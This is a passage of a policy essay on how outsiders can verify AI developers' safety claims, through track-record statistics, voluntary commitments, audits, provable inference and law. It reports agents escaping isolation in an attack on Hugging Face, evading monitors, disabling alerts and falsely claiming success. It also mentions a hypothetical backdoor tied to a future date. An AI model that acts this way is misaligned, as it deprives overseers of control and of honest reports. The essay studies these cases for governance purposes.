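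Companies can also use some of these reasons as an excuse to withhold information. A monitor's exact instructions may need to stay secret, but the case for keeping its failure rate secret is much weaker. Anthropic described its internal monitoring in an appendix to the August report and included a section on important limitations, so at least one developer thinks it can disclose a good deal without undermining its monitoring.

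Voluntary disclosure also gives companies a reason to stay silent. Anthropic got a critical headline about 133 million conversations because it reported its own mistake, which a company that said nothing about the same mistake would have avoided. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought somewhat better of the company after reading about its problems, assuming it had not left out the worst of them. That is a fair response, but few customers will read 186 pages, and a company can't count on them to reward candour. Common reporting requirements would help by making a missing disclosure as noticeable as bad news.

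The usual compromise is to publish what is safe and let a trusted outsider read the rest. Readers learned from METR's November review, for example, that a well-informed outsider disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's redactions covered METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers can compare the two organisations' interests and past accuracy, but they can't settle the disagreement from the published evidence.

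More disclosure by Anthropic could narrow the gap. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised, on the day of METR's review, that the company would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks. Companies could also agree to release redacted passages after a fixed period, except those that would still help an attacker. A training method may lose its commercial value within a year or two, and readers could then judge whether the company was right to withhold it and whether the outside reviewer described its importance fairly.

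## What a good track record shows

No frontier model is publicly known to have caused a disaster on the scale that California's law covers, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anyone can check this without reading a developer's documents, and many people find it reassuring. How much it should reassure them depends partly on arithmetic.

### One clean year

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out what an observer can conclude from a period without failure. They had in mind software for aircraft, trains and other systems whose failure could kill people.

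Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ times a year. The chance that it runs for t years without failing is e^(−λt). An observer with no idea what λ is might start by treating every value as equally likely, which statisticians call a flat prior. After t clean years, low values have become more plausible, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed by then. Bayes' rule gives each value of λ the weight

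t × e^(−λt)

where the factor t makes the weights add up to 1. To find the chance of s more clean years, the observer averages e^(−λs) over these weights:

∫ t e^(−λt) e^(−λs) dλ = t / (t + s)

One year without a disaster supports a 50% chance of avoiding one over the next year and a 9% chance (1 in 11) of avoiding one over the next ten. People have used AI chatbots widely for about four years. If chatbots were a single unchanging system, four years without a disaster would support an 80% chance for the next year and a 29% chance for the next ten.

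### Why the flat prior is pessimistic

Under a flat prior, a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures a year is as likely as a rate between 0 and 1. The prior therefore puts nearly all its weight on systems that fail almost immediately, which nobody would release. Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it "rather unrealistic".

Most observers also have evidence from tests, the design or similar systems. In the simplest version of the paper's more general formula, this evidence counts as b extra clean years, and the chance of surviving becomes (t + b) / (t + b + s). The table uses a made-up value of nine years for b.

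| Evidence | Next year | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| **One clean year, flat prior** | 50% | 9% |
| **Tests and design worth nine clean years, no use yet** | 90% | 47% |
| **The same tests and design, plus one clean year** | 91% | 50% |

The other evidence improves the figures a great deal, but the clean year then adds only one to three percentage points. Someone who is confident after a short clean record must have been nearly as confident before it. In one of the paper's examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for another million hours, an observer would have needed to put that chance at 46% before the test began.

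A design argument can help more if it supports the belief that a failure is impossible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system lacks a certain flaw, and that with the flaw it would fail about once a year. After one year without failure, the chance that the flaw is absent rises to 73%, and so does the chance of surviving the next ten years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, that good engineering practice is evidence of this kind. It makes a system more likely to have no faults, but it doesn't establish any particular failure rate.

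The obvious design argument for the safety of AI agents is isolation, since an agent needs internet access to attack anyone over the internet. But The Decoder reports that the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face got out through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, a program between them and the internet. Until then, OpenAI's belief that they were isolated would have looked reasonable.

### 275 million miles

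Road traffic shows how long a track record has to be when failures are rare. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. By the 3/n rule, they would need about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

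Prior evidence also changes how many miles of testing are needed. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used a method that assumes the worst about whatever the assessor doesn't know. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the self-driving cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million clean miles. An assessor with 10% confidence would need 476 million.

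Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in the example, but those miles included deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another driver hit him. Whether this counts as a failure of the Waymo car depends on the definition, and with so few deaths, the classification of a single crash can change the conclusion. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

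For ordinary crashes, the record is already informative. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of 50 million Waymo robotaxi miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Bishop's *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016) had suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because about a million miles would then be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to face the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers. The independent study illustrates this, since Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, despite being lower overall.

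### What the AI record leaves out

The formula t / (t + s) works in any unit, including miles or conversations, but the choice of unit matters when use is growing. If use doubles every eight months, as ChatGPT's roughly did, the next eight months will bring as much use as the product's whole history. With a flat prior, the chance of no failure in those months is 50%, however long the clean record already is.

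The record shows even less about delayed harms. At the same rate of growth, seven-eighths of all use so far is too recent to reveal a harm that takes two years to appear, so it should not count as evidence that no such harm exists.

Heavy use helps reveal rare failures that appear quickly. In data on some large computer systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A million copies of a program running at once would get through 5,000 years in under two days. But a harm that takes two years to appear would still take two years, however many copies were running.

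The copies also provide less evidence than a million separate systems would, because they share the same flaws and often receive similar requests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that assuming independent tests can make reliability estimates "extremely optimistic". A program may be very likely to pass a long series of tests even though it fails too often in use. For example, a model with a hidden trigger tied to a future date would have a perfect record until that date.

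With most software, engineers learn from failures by fixing the fault and running the program again, and the record of failures shows whether it is improving. This doesn't work for a disaster that nobody can undo, because the record shows no failures until the disaster happens. Until then, a clean record is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the risk is 1% a year, the chance of four years without a disaster is 96%. If the risk is 20% a year, the chance is still 41%, so four clean years favour the lower figure by a factor of only 2.3.

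### From one model to the next

A constant failure rate also requires a constant system, but OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra between April and September 2026. Some industries have rules for when an old record counts in a new setting. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) quotes a railway standard that recommends, for the most critical equipment, a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. A popular model accumulates a million hours of use almost immediately, but few models stay in service unchanged for two years.

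Zhao and colleagues calculated how much a safety record still counts after an update. Suppose the old version of a self-driving car has driven 69 million clean miles, enough in their example to show that it is as safe as a human driver. The distance the new version must drive to support the same claim depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean miles the new version still needs |
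|---|---|
| **100%** | None |
| **99%** | About 19 million |
| **80%** | About 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did. This is because the old version began with a strong argument that it was 100 times safer than people, while the only argument for the new version is the fairly weak one that it resembles the old version.

After GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and GPT-4o's sycophantic update, 99% confidence in a new AI model would be hard to justify. New abilities also limit what a track record shows. If a model never exploited security holes because it could not find them, its record provides no evidence about whether a successor that can find them will exploit them.

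Discarding the old record would still be a mistake. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the common practice of counting old evidence either in full or not at all. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand clean winter scenarios then count for as much as about 120 summer ones. Even this modest credit assumes that the car is unchanged, and the researchers leave changes to the system itself for future work.

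A company's record may carry over better when it concerns something that outlasts a model, such as how fast staff respond to alerts. A developer's past methodology is weaker evidence. With a flat prior on a method's chance of success, n successes in n attempts give a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that the next product will succeed. A developer with eight safe models out of eight would therefore have a 90% chance that the ninth is safe. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this formula was probably optimistic, because it assumes that the products are similar, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

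### Frequent failures, near misses and forecasts

A track record is most useful for failures that happen often and show quickly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. In some cases, an agent falsely claimed that another agent had approved its work. That is about 170 sessions for each behaviour, enough to notice if a later model behaved much better or worse on similar work.

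Near misses, which could have caused serious harm but didn't, can help people estimate the risk of rarer events. Suppose agents at one company escape from their test environments 50 times a year, and one escape in 1,000 leads to a disaster. The risk of disaster is then about 5% a year. A year without a disaster is about 95% likely, so it is almost no evidence that the risk is low, but the company should not ignore the 50 escapes.

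The figure of one in 1,000 is the weak point, because the share of escapes that end badly may rise as AI agents become more capable. For driverless cars, Bishop could reasonably expect crashes and deaths to stay linked, since the cars still have seat belts and airbags. Zhao and colleagues also warn against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. Fewer takeovers could mean that the car has improved or that its drivers have become too trusting. Similarly, fewer reported incidents with AI agents could mean that the agents have become better at hiding them, as METR fears.

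Near misses can also show which safeguards would have worked. The public account of the Hugging Face attack, as summarized in MINT Research's digest *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), concludes that monitors reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was not running those monitors during the evaluations.

The record can also test the people who assess risk. In its May 2026 report, METR judged it plausible that agents inside AI companies could start small rogue deployments. The attack that July was not quite what METR described, but hundreds of agents coordinated against their instructions, so the warning looks sound. METR had also written that routine monitoring could catch all the incidents it knew about if companies applied it. That technical judgement held up in July, and the problem was that the company had not applied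 the monitoring.

Numerical forecasts would allow a stricter test. If a developer gives each of 50 independent kinds of incident a 2% chance of happening within a year, it should expect about one to happen. If five happen, its estimates were almost certainly too low, because correct estimates would have made five or more incidents only about 0.3% likely. A developer that is often wrong about common incidents gives others little reason to trust its forecasts of catastrophes, although a good record on common incidents does not guarantee that those forecasts are accurate.

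### Forty-four incidents, out of how many?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR gathered them for its May report, before the Hugging Face attack, and scored each for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| **Its own tests of companies' models** | 18 |
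| **Anthropic's system cards** | 21 |
| **An OpenAI blog post** | 3 |
| **Anonymous reports from companies** | 2 |

The collection is good evidence that AI agents sometimes overreach and act deceptively. Twenty-five of the incidents involved both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR excluded tests designed to provoke such behaviour and believes that most of the publicly reported cases happened in real use, so developers can no longer claim that agents do these things only in such tests.

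But the total doesn't show how often agents misbehave. If the 44 incidents came from 100,000 agent sessions, the rate would be about one in 2,300, and if they came from 100 million, it would be about one in 2.3 million. Nobody has counted the sessions. Even with a count, dividing incidents by sessions, as Mengesha and colleagues divide harm by exposure, would not give a reliable rate, because METR chose its own 18 cases as the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. METR also cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

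Comparing developers by their number of public cases is even more misleading. Anthropic has 21, OpenAI has three, and Google and Meta have none, most likely because Anthropic's system cards describe individual incidents in enough detail for METR to include them. Customers who treated the count as a ranking would penalize Anthropic for disclosing the most.

### Credit for honesty

Anthropic's defenders could also argue that its openness is a reason to trust it, and this argument has some force. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or secretive, and that a candid developer would disclose a given embarrassing incident 80% of the time and a secretive one 20% of the time. After one such disclosure, the reader should think the developer is 80% likely to be candid. The absence of reports about anything worse is then more reassuring than it would be from a company that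 never admits anything.

Disclosing several incidents in one announcement deserves little more credit than disclosing one, since a single decision may account for all of them. A disclosure also deserves less credit when silence would have been riskier than usual, as when Anthropic searched its old records for break-ins only after the attack on Hugging Face had become public. A company that is open about small failures may be less open when an admission could end a product or bring a criminal case.

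Even a candid company can report only what it has noticed and understood. Anthropic's first review missed an incident, and the company later revised its explanation of the others. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, but by 31 August it had identified two alignment failures. The correction is a good sign of Anthropic's honesty, but it also shows that early diagnoses can be unreliable. Someone who trusted the company completely in July would have misunderstood what needed fixing.

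## Whether commitments can replace verification

Developers also ask the public to trust promises about what they will do. A company can write a promise in an afternoon, while an audit takes weeks or months and a law can take years.

### What a promise can do unaided

A promise can set a standard even if nobody can enforce it. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards for more capable models. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that other leading companies followed with their own versions. Staff, journalists and auditors could then compare a company's conduct with its published policy.

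Promises can also help rivals coordinate. Suppose two developers would each slow down if the other did, but neither wants to slow down alone. If each promises to slow down and believes the other, neither gains by breaking its word. If each would rather race whatever the other does, promises make no difference. Robert Aumann pointed out in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that even in the first case, a developer that secretly plans to race may still benefit when its rival slows down, so it would make the same promise as one that plans to slow down.

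A public promise can deter bad conduct, because a company that breaks one may lose customers and staff, and a government may sue it for deceiving the public. But these consequences follow only if someone notices that the company broke its promise.

### When a promise is informative

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can hold them to it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such statements can still be informative, but less so as the interests of speaker and listener diverge. Developers and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but a developer also gains from looking safe, whether or not it is.

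A costly signal can be informative even when the sender and receiver have conflicting interests. *Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) uses education as its example. If able people find a degree easier to get, employers can learn something from it even if the course taught nothing useful. A promise can also be informative if careful developers find it easier to keep and breaking it carries a heavy penalty.

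Suppose a developer gains G from being believed, and keeping its promise costs c. If it breaks the promise, outsiders find out with probability d, and it then loses F. It has three options:

- say nothing, worth 0
- promise and keep its word, worth G − c
- promise and break its word, worth G − dF

In an invented example, G is $10 million and F is $100 million. Keeping the promise costs a careful developer $4 million and a careless one $30 million, because the careless one would have to overhaul much of how it works.

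| Chance of discovery | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | Promises and keeps its word (+6) | Promises and breaks its word (+5) |
| **20%** | Promises and keeps its word (+6) | Says nothing (0) |

At 5%, both developers make the promise, so the public can't use it to tell which kind of developer made it. At 20%, only the careful one makes it. In general, the promise distinguishes the careful developer from the other when G lies between their costs and dF is greater than G.

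Verification raises d, the chance of detecting a breach, and penalties raise F, the fine. The expected penalty is d × F, so even an enormous fine has little effect if nobody can detect a breach. If a rival catches up and the careful developer's cost of keeping its promise rises from 4 to 25, breaking the promise becomes cheaper, even with a 20% chance of discovery.

Some of a company's actions are informative even without a promise. For example, giving up the right to veto an auditor's report is riskier for a company with something to hide than for one that expects a decent report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to the site's report that OpenAI would not release its next Astra model because of safety worries. Giving up the revenue from a new product is better evidence of caution than a statement is, although a company that mainly feared a lawsuit might do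 the same.

### Promises kept and changed

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined eight commitments that 16 companies had made from 2023 onwards, on subjects such as outside testing and the protection of model weights. They scored each company's publicly disclosed behaviour against a detailed rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On model weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

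As with the AI Safety Index, a low score may reflect secrecy rather than bad practice. Even in that case, the public cannot tell whether the company kept its promise, so the promise fails to provide assurance.

A vaguely worded commitment can also change meaning when it is restated. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, later claimed that it had not kept the commitment. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, chief executive Sam Altman then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of computing resources for safety measures. The two pledges could differ greatly. If the company's computing power had grown tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total. "Safety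 measures" could also include a lot of work that the first pledge did not cover.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a company can change even a fairly specific promise. In 2023, Anthropic said it would define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. It released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025. Obsolete reports that by then the policy named some abilities that would require ASL-4 but lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. It had published the change, but readers had to open a marked-up comparison of the versions to find it.

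The February 2026 change was more important. The policy had committed Anthropic to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. The old promise would have restrained Anthropic most when a rival was close, which is also when pausing would have hurt it most. Anthropic could reasonably argue that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful company. Even so, Anthropic's own decision took the promise away from anyone who had relied on it.

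### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, Altman responded within a day by pledging that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators.

Anthropic delivered the core of its pledge within five weeks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had started work with roughly the pledged access, except for a few categories such as customer data. Anthropic's arrangements with other evaluators were at an early stage.

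The same announcement says evaluators need to be independent, and rules out equity in the company or financial dependence on it. The choice of Faculty is hard to reconcile with this, because its owner, Accenture, does business with Anthropic. Anthropic could reply that a company as large as Accenture doesn't depend on this business. That may be true, but the announcement doesn't define dependence, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

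OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. It signed agreements with four credible assessors on 16 November, but gave them narrow assignments and no access to its internal messages, and restricted whom they could talk to. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio.

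OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The reply has some merit, since nobody had run such programmes at this scale before and narrow projects may well lead to broader ones. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI's assessors got so much less than Anthropic had given METR a month earlier.

OpenAI presented the November agreements as support for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September. The companies pledged, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported that month, but nobody can enforce it in court.

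The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it as a reason for acting. But a company that has made two promises on the same subject can judge itself by the easier one. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI plausibly met the accord's terms, and notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

### The case for relying on promises

Supporters of voluntary commitments can point to their speed. Anthropic had outside evaluators at work about a month after promising to bring them in. The federal bill to require independent audits was introduced seven weeks before Amodei made that promise and had not passed at the start of December.

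Commitments are also flexible. A law that required a particular test could force companies to keep running it after models had learned to recognise it, whereas a company acting under its own commitment can replace a useless test the same day. Different companies can also try different arrangements before a government picks one for all of them. For example, regulators could compare Anthropic's broad access with OpenAI's narrow assignments and learn something about which approach finds more problems.

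Mandatory audits also need clear standards and enough capable auditors. At a Washington panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, said that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standards. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he suggested drawing on established standards bodies. His members would benefit from a delay, but he is right that these definitions are missing. If a government required deep audits of every frontier developer tomorrow, the few teams able to do them could not keep up, and weaker teams would do the rest and issue reports that looked equally official.

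These reasons justify starting with promises, but not leaving them unchecked. Speed is useful only if the company does what it said, and a company that is free to replace an outdated test can also drop an inconvenient one. The shortage of auditors is partly a result of relying on promises, because few people will train for a job that exists only when developers invite them in.

Competition is the most serious difficulty. A company may make a promise it intends to keep, then find that, because of a rival, keeping it would ruin the company. Its managers can honestly conclude that the world is better off if the company keeps competing. Every competitor can reason the same way, so companies are most likely to break their promises together, and to do so when the models are most dangerous. A rule that binds all of them would remove much of that pressure, at least among companies under the same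 government.

### Turning a promise into something checkable

The first step is to word commitments so that someone could show they were broken. "We monitor our agents carefully" is almost impossible to breach. A company could instead promise that a monitor will read the reasoning of every agent with a possible route to the internet, including during evaluations, and that a person will review each serious alert within an hour. Logs could show whether the company did this. OpenAI would have broken such a promise in July, when it ran cybersecurity evaluations without those monitors.

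"Employee-like access" also needs a precise definition, because employees' access varies by role. METR offered a better definition in October. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted by Mother Jones. An auditor can compare its permissions with those of a named internal team and publish the differences.

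An outside auditor can check the terms of a commitment, provided the developer can't choose a lenient auditor. The Gujarat experiment showed how much letting companies choose their own auditors can distort results.

#### Protected whistleblowers

Auditors also need people who can tell them where to look. Until 2024, OpenAI's contracts had clauses that required departing employees to keep silent and let the company revoke stock options they had already received. Altman said the company removed these clauses that May, The Decoder reports. Employees who could lose years of pay by speaking would have been unlikely to expose a broken promise.

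Allowing employees to speak doesn't by itself protect them from being fired for it. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff whose work involves safety incidents, and only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. Embedded evaluators are not on that list, so an engineer who told one that a monitor was off would have to rely on another law or the evaluator's contract for any protection.

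Adding accredited auditors to the list would easily close that gap. In the EU, legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect employees who disclose problems.

#### Technical proofs

For some promises, mathematics can replace trust almost entirely. An auditor normally can't confirm that the model it tested is the one the developer serves to the public. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem. It works in three steps:

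1. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, which does not reveal the weights.
2. For a given prompt and reply, it generates a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the reply.
3. Anyone with the fingerprint, prompt, reply and proof can check them. If the reply came from another model, the check fails.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives results for Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the fingerprint took about 39 minutes, and it could be used for about 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 17 seconds.

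Producing proofs took about 72 times as much graphics-processor time as running the model normally, and up to 94 times under the heaviest load. An auditor could reduce the computation by asking for proofs of a random sample after the replies had gone out. If the provider had used a different model for 1% of its replies, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Proving one reply in 1,000 would add only about 7% to total processor time at the 72-fold rate.

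Anthropic's FlashProve prototype is not ready for use in commercial services. It handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than many real conversations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). It also covers a special version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks its next token in a fixed way, while commercial services usually use other arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 stored replies from conventional software matched the special version's top choice at every position. An honest provider would therefore fail a strict check unless it changed how it runs its models. Anthropic has not announced any plan to build FlashProve into its commercial services.

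Even a perfect proof system would show only which model wrote a reply, not whether the model was safe or its filters were on. When Anthropic failed to apply its biological-weapons filters to contractors' conversations, every reply could still have come with a valid proof.

A much simpler tool can protect other promises. Before a test, a developer can write down which result would worry it and publish a hash of the document, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. It can reveal the document after the test so readers can confirm that the developer did not change the threshold. This takes almost no effort and keeps the test confidential while it is running.

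### What the law requires

Laws can supply the penalties, and a few also require the checks.

| Measure | Outside audits or evaluations | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Signatories to the code's safety chapter commit to outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| **California, SB 53** | Not required; developers disclose how far outsiders took part | In force since January 2026 |
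| **New York, RAISE Act** | Not required | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Annual audits | Audits start in 2028 |
| **Federal FRONTIER Act** | Independent audits by licensed organisations | A bill that its sponsors are rewriting |
| **White House Accord** | Pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators | Signed in September 2026; unenforceable |

The European code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the act, which is binding. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One potentially large exception in the code allows a developer to go without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones and found none.

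SB 53 makes large developers answerable for their own promises by requiring them to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This discourages quiet changes but still allows developers to revise their frameworks. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge.

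A company can also reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. A law that enforces voluntary promises without setting a minimum penalises a company that narrowly misses a precise promise, but not one that promised only generalities. The fines are also small for companies of this size. With a 20% chance of discovery, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $200,000. New York's fines are similar, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

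California legislators have also proposed ways to build a profession of AI auditors. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed private bodies that would certify AI systems and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give developers a strong incentive to seek an audit, but also to choose the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, from the same year, proposed having AI auditors enrol with the state and letting the public report their misconduct. The two bills would work better together than separately.

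#### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would set a national minimum. Its requirements would depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

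In the system Fathom (2026) describes, the government would license competing organisations to verify whether a developer had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved poor. Fathom, a nonprofit, has long campaigned for such a system, but it wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps early, rather than only when a catastrophe is imminent.

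CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the audit requirement, though not the whole bill. This support is more informative than a promise to accept audits, because a company can't withdraw from a law once it passes. However, OpenAI risks little by supporting the requirement while the bill is unlikely to pass.

The most heated dispute has been over state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, giving a requirement like Illinois's annual audits a better chance of remaining in force. The full text was not yet public at the end of November.

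The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass by then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Democrats will control the next House. Even so, at the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect one to be signed in that time. Keith also reports that Utah legislators are considering their own mandatory audits and ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay the auditor.

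### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents on 16 November 2026, the same day the company signed with its four assessors. The attack had not met SB 53's reporting threshold, so he relied on older, more general laws.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims against OpenAI. The first is that the company broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

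The first claim tests whether a voluntary promise can have legal force. If Bonta wins it, any developer that advertises its safety in California will have to consider whether it could prove what it says. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. OpenAI also said it had been transparent about the problem and had strengthened its safeguards. Other companies having the same problem may be relevant to whether OpenAI was unusually careless, but it does not excuse a misleading statement.

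The financial penalty could be trivial or very large, depending on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a single audit at their lowest level to cost. If it counted every misleading statement to every customer, the total would be much larger. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalty.

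An authority with legal powers can learn about failures that happen during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the office of California attorney general Rob Bonta that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are self-reported and are not confirmed attacks. Bonta also had a closer relationship with the company than most regulators do. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. OpenAI can't rewrite the agreement alone, so these commitments are much stronger than promises in a blog post.

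But the suit could make other companies less open. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its published research on how hard capable models are to supervise. A lawyer at a rival company might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings, or not to look for them. A law could require such reports and protect honest ones from being used as evidence of deception, while still punishing the conduct they describe.

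By early December, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.
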